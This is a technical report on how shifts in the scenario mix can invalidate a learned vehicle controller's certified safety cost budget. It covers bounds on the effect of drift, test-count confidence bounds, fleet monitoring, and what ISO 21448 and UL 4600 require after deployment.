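# Monitoring whether a deployed learned controller still faces the conditions its safety budget was certified for

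## What does a certified cost budget promise, and under which conditions?

A learned controller is a control policy that engineers train instead of writing out its rules. It turns sensor readings into commands, and it stays fixed between software updates. An episode is one bounded run of the controller, such as a car trip or an aircraft landing. To measure safety, engineers record a number called the safety cost for every episode. In the simplest scheme, the cost is 1 if a hazardous event occurred and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of episodes with a hazardous event. The cost budget is the highest expected cost per episode that the developer and the assessor accept. Certifying the controller means showing that its expected cost is within that budget.

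### A constraint on an average

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for good results and adjusts its policy to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate measure of cost for safety. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes the standard formulation, in which every step of an episode yields a reward and a nonnegative cost, and both add up over the episode. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a budget d. One common technique subtracts a penalty from the reward and raises the penalty's weight for as long as the estimated average cost exceeds d. The expected cost is an average over episodes, and how often each episode occurs depends on the policy, the starting conditions and the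 way the surroundings respond. Training changes only the policy, so even if the policy is then frozen, the expected cost can change when the starting conditions or the surroundings do.

To see how, sort the episodes into scenario classes, groups that share the conditions that matter for safety, such as trips through unpowered traffic signals. Write p_k for the share of episodes in class k and c_k for the expected cost of an episode in that class. The certified claim is then

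J(p) = Σ p_k c_k ≤ d,

where the sum runs over all classes and the shares add up to 1. This is just the rule for averaging over groups. The list of classes with their shares is the operational profile, and the profile that the assessor relied on is the certified profile. Whatever lies between J(p) and d at certification is the headroom.

An example from outside driving shows how much the shares matter. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and a customer who wants 90% accuracy in Germany. The classifier's accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With Germany's actual ratio of about three dogs to four cats, it is 90.7%. The same classifier can therefore meet or miss the 90% target depending on the mix of animals.

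Vehicle safety research uses the same weighted sum under other names. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) estimates an automated vehicle's risk by multiplying how often each scenario occurs, how likely a crash then is, and how bad the crash would be, and adding up the products. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) also requires the sum to stay below an upper bound before release, which is effectively a cost budget.

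A certified cost budget limits the average cost over a stated profile, not the cost of any single episode. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. On one simulated navigation task with the same budget, policies trained with a standard constrained method averaged a cost of 19, while the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes average cost from the cost of a single episode, and adds that the expected cost can't be observed, only estimated from finitely many runs. Some methods guarantee "with high probability" that the average is within budget, but that probability does not apply to the cost of the next episode.

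The inequality also does not bound the cost of any one class. A class that makes up one trip in a hundred can have an expected cost of ten times the budget and still use only a tenth of it. Such a class does not invalidate the certificate as long as it stays rare.

The average is also taken over the long run. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) interprets a failure probability as the relative frequency of failures in an endless sequence of inputs drawn independently from the profile. Trips on real roads are not independent, because a snowstorm reaches every vehicle in a city on the same evening. A fleet's failure rate can therefore be far above its average for a night without contradicting the claim.

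### Where the shares come from

Software engineers needed operational profiles long before anyone trained a controller. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described the profile as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traced the idea to a 1987 book written with Iannino and Okumoto, whose purpose was to make tests realistic enough that the measured reliability would match what users experience. A tester lists a system's operations with their probabilities and divides the test cases in proportion. Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* gives the example of a call-forwarding service in which processing a fax call accounts for 17% of use and therefore gets 85 of 500 test cases. If the schedule cuts testing short, the most-used operations will still have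 had the most testing.

Engineers soon discovered the weakness of this arrangement. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), a Bell Labs paper, compared a large system's expected reliability with the reliability measured in its beta test, and attributed the gap to a difference in operational profile. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, treated the problem as one of certification. If the profile is wrong from the start, or usage changes later, slowly or quickly, the certified figure will probably be too optimistic, because testing has removed faults from the parts that people were expected to use and left them in the rest. Wohlin gives the example of a small hypothetical telecommunications system that meets its requirement of 50 time units between failures under the expected profile, with an estimated eight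 faults remaining. Under a new profile, six of the seven simulated intervals between failures are shorter than 50 time units, and the shortest is one.

Wohlin's reason for expecting a drop applies only partly to a learned controller, because nobody removes faults from a neural network one at a time. But if training has concentrated on common situations, the controller may well be worse in rare ones, and in that case a shift towards them will raise the cost. A shift can also lower the cost. In the scheme of Haensel and colleagues, a new profile sometimes satisfies the same upper bound with fewer tests than the old one needed.

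The most direct way for a developer to estimate the numbers p_k is from logs. Haensel and colleagues count how many inputs fall in each class, divide by the total, and keep adding new counts as vehicles drive. One car would update the profile slowly, so they pool the counts of the whole fleet. In their scenario, the developer first assumes a profile for one city, releases the vehicles based on that profile, and corrects it afterwards with the fleet's data.

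Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate the profile by fitting a smooth density to an existing dataset, and warn that this works only if the dataset is a random sample of real operation. Training sets often don't meet this condition, because developers tend to balance them so that the model sees plenty of every category. A profile estimated from a balanced set would overstate how often rare categories occur.

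Simulation can replace logs where nobody has driven yet, but the resulting shares are only as good as the traffic model behind them. Its main use is to estimate the other factor, c_k. Op den Camp and de Gelder take the frequencies of scenarios from vehicles in everyday traffic and use simulation for the probability and consequences of a crash. Haensel and colleagues instead use a statistical rule of thumb that puts the failure probability at 1/(2 + t) after t tests in a class without a failure, so 98 such tests give one in a hundred. A class with few tests therefore has a high assumed cost even if the system has never failed in it.

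Expert judgement and published statistics fill the remaining gaps. Wiesbrock, whose main example is automatic train operation, considers it hopeless to ask people for the probability of every combination of track, signal and weather. Modellers instead state how often each feature occurs overall and how the features depend on one another, and an algorithm completes the joint distribution. According to Musa, earlier releases, similar systems and the business case usually contain usable rates, and reasonable estimates can be used when they don't, because a profile with errors is still far better than none.

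That is good advice for dividing up test cases, but it is less reassuring for a cost budget, because an error in a class's share is multiplied by the cost of that class in J(p). The most damaging errors are in classes that are both rare and costly, and those classes have the fewest observations.

### Permitted conditions and their frequencies

Developers of automated vehicles already write down the conditions for which they design a system. These conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD, which the safety standards define in some detail. A vehicle can be inside its ODD but outside its certificate, because the ODD specifies only which conditions are permitted, while the certificate also depends on the profile, which is how often each condition occurs.

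In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024), a specification of an operational design domain (ODD) is a list of statements, each of which is true or false at a given time and place. The paper's example has three statements: the system operates only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, and at up to 60 km/h. Such a list does not record how often anything happens. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, accordingly describe the ODD as an operational profile without its distribution. Adding a distribution over the permitted scenarios gives a profile, so any number of different profiles can fit the same ODD.

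Suppose Shakeri's motorway system makes a third of its trips on wet roads in summer and two thirds in winter. None of the three statements is about rain, so a monitor that checks them on every trip will find them true in both seasons and raise no alarm. If the controller is worse on wet roads, J(p) still rises in winter, and whether it stays below d depends on the headroom. An ODD check tests each trip separately, so it cannot detect a change in the profile, which is a property of many trips together.

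### Three ways for the claim to fail

Suppose that conditions change after certification, and mark the new values with a prime. The change in expected cost splits exactly into three parts:

J′ − J = p_new c_new + Σ (p′_k − p_k) c_k + Σ p′_k (c′_k − c_k).

Both sums run over the certified classes, and p_new is the share of episodes that now belong to none of them.

The term p_new c_new covers situations outside the certified classes. For example, a car whose classes cover dry, wet and icy roads may come to a street under half a metre of flood water. The assessor has no value of c_new for this situation, so the old calculation gives no estimate for it. Such a situation will often lie outside the ODD too, but it can also lie inside, because an ODD can contain infinitely many situations and a finite list of classes may have missed one.

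Scenario-mix drift accounts for Σ (p′_k − p_k) c_k, the change in cost when the share of each class changes but the cost within each class stays the same. Suppose an operator extends its service past midnight, and night trips go from a tenth of all trips to a third. The assessor included night trips, and the controller handles each one as well as before, but their share has grown. Haensel and colleagues expect this kind of drift whenever a fleet moves to a new city. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks as causes, and list such changes in the mix among the unsolved problems of vehicle testing.

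Within-class drift is a change in the cost of a class, and it contributes Σ p′_k (c′_k − c_k) to the change in expected cost. For example, turns across a cycle lane may make up the same share of trips as last year, but if many of the cyclists have since bought electric bicycles, they arrive faster than before and the controller misjudges more gaps. Counting how often each scenario occurs would not detect this change.

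Whether a change counts as scenario-mix drift or within-class drift depends on how finely the classes are divided. If "wet road" covers both drizzle and cloudburst, a season of cloudbursts raises the cost of that class and looks like within-class drift. If drizzle and cloudburst are separate classes, the same season shows up as a change in shares. Wiesbrock proposes splitting classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same for any two samples from one class, at which point a change in the weather can alter only the shares. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone has the capacity to do this systematically, and recommends dividing the classes as finely as the modeller can manage. However, each finer class contains fewer episodes from which to estimate its share and its cost.

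## How far can a change in scenario frequencies raise the expected cost?

As long as every episode still falls into one of the certified classes, the change in expected cost has only two parts. With q_k and c′_k for the current share and cost of class k, the change is Σ q_k c′_k − Σ p_k c_k, and subtracting Σ q_k c_k and adding it back gives

J′(q) − J(p) = Σ (q_k − p_k) c_k + Σ q_k (c′_k − c_k).

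The first sum is the scenario-mix drift, and the second is the within-class drift. If only the mix has drifted, the size of the change in expected cost depends on which classes have become more frequent and how high their expected costs are.

### Four classes and one budget

A hypothetical robotaxi fleet has a safety cost of 0 or 1 per trip and four scenario classes, where "dark signals" are traffic signals without power.

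| Scenario class | Share of trips | Expected cost per trip | Contribution to J(p) | Share at which the headroom is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 90% | 0.001 | 0.0009 | – |
| Heavy rain | 8% | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 23% |
| Road works | 1.5% | 0.04 | 0.0006 | 3.0% |
| Dark signals | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 1.1% |

The contributions add up to an expected cost of 0.0024. The budget is 0.003, so the headroom is 0.0006, or six hazardous events per 10,000 trips.

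Shares add up to 1, so one class can grow only if another shrinks. The last column assumes that all the growth comes out of clear-road trips. Each percentage point that goes to dark signals then adds 0.01 × (0.10 − 0.001), or about 0.001, to the expected cost. An increase of 0.6 points, from 0.5% to 1.1% of trips, uses up the headroom. Each point that goes to heavy rain adds only 0.00004, so rain can grow by 15 points, from 8% to 23%, before the headroom is gone. An operator would almost certainly notice that much more rain, but could much more easily overlook a rise in dark signals from 5 to 11 trips in a thousand.

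Several small shifts can also put the fleet over budget together, even if none of them would alone. If rain rises to 12%, road works to 2% and dark signals to 0.8%, each class is still well below its limit in the table, but the expected cost rises to 0.00305, which is over budget.

The expected cost rises more when a scenario's share and cost increase together. Suppose a power cut doubles the share of trips through dark signals to 1%, and confused drivers at the junctions double the cost of such a trip to 0.20. The mix-drift sum is then 0.0005 and the within-class sum is 0.001. If the share had stayed at 0.5%, the doubled cost would have added only 0.0005. The other 0.0005 in the within-class sum arises because the trips that became more dangerous also became more frequent. An engineer who tracks the shares and multiplies them by the certified costs would see only a third of the total increase.

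### How much a distance between profiles reveals

Statisticians often measure how far apart two profiles are by the total variation distance D, which is half the sum of the absolute differences |q_k − p_k|. Whatever share some classes gain, others lose, so D is the fraction of episodes that has moved from one class to another. The gained share costs at most c_max per episode, the cost of the worst class, and the lost share cost at least c_min, that of the best. Therefore

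Σ (q_k − p_k) c_k ≤ D × (c_max − c_min).

The two sides are equal when the entire shift is from the lowest-cost class to the highest-cost class. In the robotaxi example, c_max − c_min is 0.099, so a shift of less than 0.6% of trips can't push the expected cost over the budget, whichever classes the trips move between.

For larger shifts, the distance alone is a poor guide to the increase in expected cost. The move from 8% to 23% rain has D = 0.15, for which the inequality allows an increase of 0.0149, about 25 times the actual one. If the same 15% of trips had shifted to dark signals instead, the expected cost would have risen by the full 0.0149, to nearly six times the budget. An alarm set at D = 0.006 would go off every rainy month, while one set high enough to tolerate the rain would miss a shift to dark signals that put the expected cost far over budget. The distance is more informative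 if each difference in share is weighted by the cost of its class.

Another bound requires only the total J(p) and the class shares, so the assessor need not know the individual costs. Let S be the largest of the growth factors q_k/p_k. Since J(q) = Σ (q_k/p_k) p_k c_k, the expected cost under the new profile is at most S times J(p). The budget in the example is 25% above the expected cost, so the fleet stays within it as long as no class's share grows by more than a quarter of its original value. This condition is strict, since it allows dark signals to rise only to 0.625%.

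### Class costs known only from tests

The example treats the class costs as known, but an assessor has only estimates of them.

If a class's true cost is c, the probability that the controller completes t independent test episodes in that class without a hazardous event is (1 − c)^t. The 95% upper bound on the cost is the value of c at which this probability falls to 5%, which is roughly ln(20)/t, or 3/t. The 99% upper bound is about 4.6/t.

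Thirty tests at dark signals without a failure are compatible with a cost of up to about 0.1. Because the observed failure rate is zero, an estimate of expected cost based on observed rates falls as dark signals displace clear-road trips, even though the upper bound rises. Drift towards a class with few tests can therefore undermine a certificate well before the point estimate rises, and sometimes while it is falling.

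Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out how such a bound changes with the demand profile. They had in mind nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when a measurement leaves its safe range. At Britain's Sizewell B power station, assessors ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computer-based protection system to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand demands. The standard calculation is valid only if each type of demand makes up the same share of the tests as it does of real operation.

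To drop that condition, let n_k be the number of failure-free tests in class k. The clean record as a whole is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any set of class costs for which Σ n_k c_k is at most about 3. One can picture this as three units of undetected failure that a pessimist may distribute among the classes. A cost of c_k in class k uses up n_k c_k units and adds q_k c_k to the expected cost. The pessimist does the most damage by putting everything into the class with the fewest tests relative to its current share, which gives

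expected cost ≤ 3 × max(q_k/n_k).

If the N tests followed the certified profile, then n_k = N p_k. The bound is then 3/N while the profile holds, and a new profile multiplies it by S, where S is again the largest growth factor.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. The upper bound is 0.001. If the rarest class then gains ten percentage points from the most common one, the bound rises to 0.040, while the simplified formula above gives 0.051. Even a tiny absolute error in a share can matter. If engineers estimate that a class makes up one demand in a million, but it might be one in ten thousand, the bound may be off by a factor of a hundred.

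Not knowing the class costs also changes which shifts matter. If the only evidence for a controller covering the four robotaxi classes is 1,000 clean trips in the certified proportions, the upper bound on its expected cost is 3/1,000, exactly the budget. If heavy rain then doubles from 8% to 16%, the bound nearly doubles, to 0.0059. With the class costs from the table, the same shift would bring the expected cost to only 0.0027. Rain was harmless there because the assessor knew it was fairly safe, which the 80 clean trips in heavy rain are not enough to establish.

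One can object that this is too pessimistic. A controller that copes with hundreds of wet roads is probably not hopeless at road works, and the bound gives it no credit for that. But the credit would have to come from an argument about how the controller generalises, since the test counts contain no such information. More generous formulas have their own problems. Bishop and Povyakalo examine one by Ehrenberger, which adds up q_k²/n_k over the classes and multiplies by the same factor of 3. In their example it gives about 0.006, less than a sixth of the correct bound. (The paper prints 0.002, apparently without the factor of 3.)

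A developer can also guard against such changes in advance by running more tests. In the same example, 300 additional tests in the rarest class, a tenth of the original total, would have limited the worst effect of any ten-point gain to little more than a doubling. With enough tests in every class, the certificate doesn't depend on the profile at all. For instance, 1,000 clean tests in each of the four robotaxi classes give a bound of 0.003 for every possible mix. This requires 4,000 tests instead of 1,000, and with hundreds of classes the number soon becomes prohibitive.

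Bishop (2002) reached a similar conclusion in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* by counting how often each piece of a program runs. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, the probability that it goes undetected for T tests and then causes a failure on the next is λ(1 − λ)^T, which is less than 1/(eT) for every λ. With N faults, the bound on the probability of failure is N/(eT). Bishop adjusts this bound for a new profile by comparing how often each piece of code runs under the old and new profiles, giving longer pieces more weight. In a toy program with two equally long branches, if tests take one branch 99% of the time and users take both equally, the bound grows 17-fold. If the tests had taken both branches equally, no change in how often users take each one could raise the bound. The method doesn't suit a typical neural network, in which every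 input passes through the same layers, but its lesson about lopsided testing also applies to scenario classes.

### A simulated move from Lübeck to Chandigarh

Haensel and colleagues combined a changing profile with test counts in a simulation of a fleet that expands to a second city. The simulated cars, whose steering follows a fixed geometric rule and is not learned, drove more than 6,334 kilometres on street maps of Lübeck in Germany and Chandigarh in India. A clustering algorithm sorted the recorded situations into 200 classes by planned path, position, speed and heading. The fleet starts in Lübeck, and the share of data from Chandigarh then rises to one half, as it would if the fleet came to serve both cities equally.

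A rule of thumb puts the cost c of a class after t clean tests at 1/(2 + t). This is the average value of c after the tests if every value between 0 and 1 was considered equally likely beforehand. For large t, it is about a third of the 95% bound. For a fixed total number of tests, the weighted sum of these costs is lowest when 2 + t is proportional to the square root of each class's share. A class with a hundredth of another's share then gets about a tenth as many tests, whereas Musa's proportional rule would give it a hundredth as many.

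After release, the profile changes and the old allocation no longer fits. Haensel and colleagues compare three strategies:

- Maintain the bound: recompute the risk at every update of the profile, and run just enough new tests to bring it back under the limit.
- Keep improving: run a fixed number of new tests per update, placed where they lower the risk most.
- Combine the two: run the fixed number, and add more whenever the limit would still be exceeded.

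With the maintenance strategy, the fleet needed almost no new tests while it stayed in Lübeck, many during the expansion, and fewer again as the profile settled. The fixed-number strategy, which added 200 tests to an initial 1.8 million, kept the risk below the limit for a time, but the risk eventually exceeded it. The combined strategy kept the risk lower and corrected sharp rises more strongly. All of these results come from the formula, which assumes that every test was passed, so they show how the evidence weakens as the profile changes. They don't measure how much worse the cars drove in Chandigarh.

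The printed numbers are also inconsistent. The hazard in the simulation is a tyre blowout, and the risk limit is 10⁻⁴ per control decision. Haensel and colleagues take a rate of one blowout in 16,278 kilometres and assume 200 decisions per kilometre, which makes about 3 × 10⁻⁷ blowouts per decision. An untested class has an assumed failure probability of 1/2, so the risk without any tests would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 650 times below the limit, and the 1.8 million tests would be unnecessary. Without the blowout rate, their allocation formula requires at most 2.0 million tests for 200 classes, and somewhat fewer when the shares are unequal, which fits the 1.8 million well. The simulation very probably omitted the rate, in which case the limit of 10⁻⁴ applies to the probability of failure once a tyre has burst. Because there is only one hazard, including its rate would scale the cost of every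 class equally, so the comparison of the strategies still holds, but the absolute level of risk is wrong.

With an assumed failure probability of 1/2, a class that never occurred in Lübeck and received no tests would use up the entire limit if its share in the new city were 0.02%.

The scheme's cumulative count of situations is more troubling for anyone who wants to copy it, because the longer a fleet has driven, the less a recent change shows. Suppose the robotaxi fleet has logged a million trips, 0.5% of them through dark signals, when that share jumps to 2%. The expected cost immediately rises to 0.0039, well over budget. After another 100,000 trips, the cumulative share has reached only 0.64%, which still looks safe. It passes the critical 1.1% about 680,000 trips after the change, when there have been roughly 1,000 more hazardous events than at the certified rate. Haensel and colleagues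 mention weighting data by age as future work. Any such weighting would speed up detection but make the estimates noisier.

### Accident-free miles that make the forecast worse

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, gives an example in which the initial estimate of the operating profile counts for only 100 miles of driving. Five cars then drive 100 miles each in five kinds of operating condition, without an accident. The assessor had expected the worst condition to make up 10% of the miles, but it accounts for 127 of the 500, which raises its estimated share to 23%.

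The clean record lowers the estimated accident rate in every condition, in the worst one from 6.6 to 4.7 per thousand miles. But Popov's figures imply that the forecast for the whole fleet rises from about 2.3 accidents per thousand miles before the drive to 2.45 after it. The split from the beginning of this section explains the rise, since the shift in shares adds 0.77 and the lower estimates within the conditions subtract only 0.61. (Here c′_k − c_k is a change in the assessor's beliefs, since the cars are the same.) An assessor who uses a single accident rate for all miles misses the shift and concludes that the forecast has improved.

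Popov calls the numbers contrived, and the accident rates are far too high for a real fleet. But the same effect can occur whenever a dangerous condition turns out to be more common than expected and the fleet has driven too few miles in it to show that it is safer than feared.

A fleet can also meet a safety limit on average while individual cars exceed it. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025), each car estimates the share of its miles in each condition from its own trips, but takes the accident rate for each condition from the whole fleet, which has far more data. Among the five cars above, the one with 7 of its 100 miles in the worst condition would have a predicted rate of about 1.9 accidents per thousand miles. A car with 45 such miles would have a rate of about 2.6, so it would exceed a limit of 2.5 even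 though the fleet meets it. Popov suggests that a manufacturer could restrict a warning or recall to the cars whose profile violates the safety claim.

### What real fleets have published

Published crash statistics support the view that the place and type of driving matter, but they supply only part of what is needed to calculate the expected cost. The robotaxi company Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes human benchmarks that it could tailor to different ODDs. Without such tailoring, a fleet that avoids difficult roads would look safer than it is. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises later comparisons. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A study of 56.7 million miles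 divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Another study used insurance claims and calibrated the human benchmark by zip code.

The unequal reductions suggest that the advantage over human drivers would change with the mix of roads. It is hard to derive the size of this change from crash counts, because the number of crashes in a class reflects the product p_k c_k. In the robotaxi example, dark signals account for 21% of all hazardous events. They would still account for 21% if they were ten times as common and a tenth as dangerous, but another percentage point of such trips would then add about 0.0001 to the expected cost instead of 0.001. To separate the two factors, an analyst needs the miles driven in each condition, including the uneventful ones. Popov looked for a field dataset detailed enough to try the method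 on, and found none among the accident databases of the United States, Britain and Germany.

Operators have those miles, so they can estimate the accident rate in a new city before a fleet enters it. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) proposes weighting the current accident rate for each condition by the mix of conditions expected in the new area. The result is J(q) with the old costs, and it is correct as long as the within-class drift is zero.

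Expected costs may differ between cities even when the mix of driving conditions is the same. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) asks how an insurer should set a rate for a city where an operator has never driven, and argues that the insurer can't treat such a city as another draw from the risks already seen. For example, software trained mostly on the streets of Phoenix may do worse in the denser grid of San Francisco. Jang's model therefore includes measurable features of the driving, such as the proportions of different road types and of hours in rain or fog, plus a separate effect for each city, each software version and each combination of the two. The features capture the mix, and the added effects allow for the remaining differences in cost between cities.

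The data are still thin for this purpose. Jang uses 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, with more than 90% of the miles in three of them. The model combines each city's own record with the average across cities. The weight on the city's own record is between 0.12 and 0.46, so even for the best-documented city, more than half of the estimate comes from the average. To draw more on data from similar places, Jang trained a measure of similarity between places, because downtown Phoenix may have more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs. By Jang's calculation, the measure's benefit would be detectable only with about twelve cities in service.

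## What do safety standards require once a system is in use?

When the scenario mix drifts, the vehicle's sensors and software still work as they did at release. ISO 26262, the long-established standard for vehicle electronics, is therefore of little help, because it deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022).

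### Hazards without a fault

Under SOTIF, such a hazard comes from a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit to what the equipment can do. The insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes, although no part has failed. The brake's limited accuracy is the insufficiency, and whatever made it misread that sign is the triggering condition. Some scenario classes contain more triggering conditions than others, which is one reason their expected costs differ.

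ISO 21448 defines the ODD as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These conditions can concern place, time, the surroundings or the system itself, but the definition doesn't include how often they occur. The standard addresses frequency through two other terms. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk and can be a rate derived from traffic statistics, such as one accident per X km. A validation target is a value used to argue that the criterion is met, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours.

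An accident rate per kilometre is a cost budget in other units. If the hypothetical robotaxi fleet's trips average 10 km, its budget of 0.003 hazardous events per trip is about one event per 3,300 km. Both are averages that depend on the mix of driving. According to a note in the standard, validation targets depend in this way on target markets and operational scenarios.

The note matters because an endurance run is mainly evidence about the mix of conditions it took place in. Of the 1,000 clean trips that would support the robotaxi budget, only five pass through dark signals, and five clean trips are compatible with a failure probability of up to 45%. If the operator moved the fleet to a city with frequent power cuts, an assessor could cite the note and ask for a new target. The note gives less support for that request when the mix changes in a city where the fleet already drives, because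 the market has not changed.

ISO added Clause 13 in 2022 for the period after end users have received the function. It covers topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving SOTIF issues. The standard's introduction gives field monitoring of SOTIF incidents as an example of a measure to take during operation. This process works well for finding new triggering conditions, because an incident draws attention to them. Drift in how often dark signals occur is harder to notice this way, because the developer already knew about them and no single trip through one is an issue. A developer could still include the operational profile among the topics for observation. ISO lists the current edition as due for revision, so the next one could mention this explicitly.

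### The safety case and its indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products from Underwriters Laboratories, is more definite about the role of the period after release. It concerns the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment. The argument is usually arranged as a tree. A claim such as "the expected cost is within budget" is at the top, the claims that together support it are below, and test results and other evidence are at the bottom.

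*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes ANSI/UL 4600 as a set of numbered clauses that state what the safety case must contain, with "prompt elements" under each clause that give the details to address. A prompt element can be mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or a pitfall. The standard prescribes no particular technology. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a member of its voting panel, an independent assessor must audit the safety case for completeness and traceability, but the assessor may work for the developer. The developer doesn't have to publish the safety case, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it contains an operational profile.

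UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, or SPIs. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric, obtained by measurement, that is compared with a threshold to support or refute a claim in the safety case. The standard has since adopted this definition. The rate at which a camera misses pedestrians, say 1%, becomes an SPI only when engineers have worked out what rate is safe given the vehicle's other sensors. Smoothness in cornering is an ordinary performance indicator unless a safety claim depends on it. If an SPI does not meet its threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to correct the safety case or the system.

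Lagging safety performance indicators (SPIs) record harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading SPIs record warning signs, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. UL 4600 does not accept lagging SPIs alone. It also highly recommends that developers compare predictions based on leading SPIs with later results from lagging SPIs, and recalibrate.

### A scenario share as an indicator

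A frequency monitor fits the definition of an SPI. In the robotaxi example, the metric could be the share of trips that pass through dark signals, measured over a stated number of recent trips. The threshold could be 1.1%, the share at which no headroom remains. This would be a leading SPI because the share rises before the additional hazardous events have accumulated.

The developer has to choose the claim associated with an SPI carefully. Suppose dark signals rise to 1.2% of trips while heavy rain falls from 8% to 5%. The SPI is violated, but the expected cost is 0.00297, just within the budget. The violation therefore refutes the claim that dark-signal trips stay at or below 1.1%, but only weakens the support for the claim about the budget. Several small increases can also add up to exceed the budget without violating any SPI.

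A single SPI on the weighted sum Σ q_k c_k, with the budget of 0.003 as its threshold, avoids both errors as long as the class costs c_k are right. Koopman and Kane set no limit on how complicated the comparison may be, so this sum qualifies as an SPI. Separate SPIs for each class still help show which class has grown.

Both kinds need data from the whole fleet. Koopman and Kane use the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km. A single incident in one car doesn't show that the fleet is over budget, because it may be the one the budget allows. Even if incidents occur at exactly the budgeted rate, there is a 26% chance of at least two in 100 million km, but only a 2% chance of at least four. Data from one car can also be misleading about shares. A car that spends a week in a district without power may meet dark traffic signals on every trip, while the share of such trips across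 the fleet hardly changes.

Ratiu and colleagues set out why anyone should expect SPIs to keep a safety case valid. Their argument has three parts:

- Developers define enough SPIs to cover the important claims, including leading ones that leave time to react.
- They collect violations dependably and analyse the cause of each one.
- They respond by correcting the safety case, restricting operation or changing the system, for instance its software or training data.

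Restrictions range from lower speeds and smaller service areas to grounding the fleet. The required response time depends on the added risk and the size of the fleet. If dark signals rose to 2% of trips, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day would exceed the budget by about nine hazardous events a day, while a fleet making 100 trips a day would exceed it by about one every eleven days.

The paper then lists eleven objections to its own argument. Several concern time, since the analysis may take too long or the response may come too late. Another is that although a violated SPI refutes its claim, the claim may be false even while the SPI holds. For example, if confused drivers tripled the cost of a dark-signal trip to 0.30, the expected cost would rise over budget to 0.0034, but neither the frequency SPI nor the weighted sum would detect the increase.

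To find such gaps, Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the SPIs themselves. One of them detects system-level losses that occur although no SPI lower in the safety case was violated. It would reveal the tripled cost, but only after the losses. Ratiu and colleagues argue for the approach but do not test it on fleet data, so it is unclear how much warning a real set of SPIs would give.

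*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems and also stresses monitoring after deployment. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan consider ISO 26262 and SOTIF insufficient for the higher levels of automation, where the system does the driving, although SOTIF formally covers those levels. In ISO 5083, a safety case shows that particular features are acceptably safe in particular environments. That wording names the environment, but a profile would also need to state how often each part of it occurs.

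### Comparing current conditions with the ODD

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Specification for operational design domain* (ISO, 2023), sets out how to write down an ODD. It groups conditions into scenery, environment and moving elements, and divides these into attributes such as road type, rainfall or lane markings. Developers have to define the limits objectively. If a system can handle only light rain, for example, the ODD should specify rainfall of less than 2.5 mm per hour.

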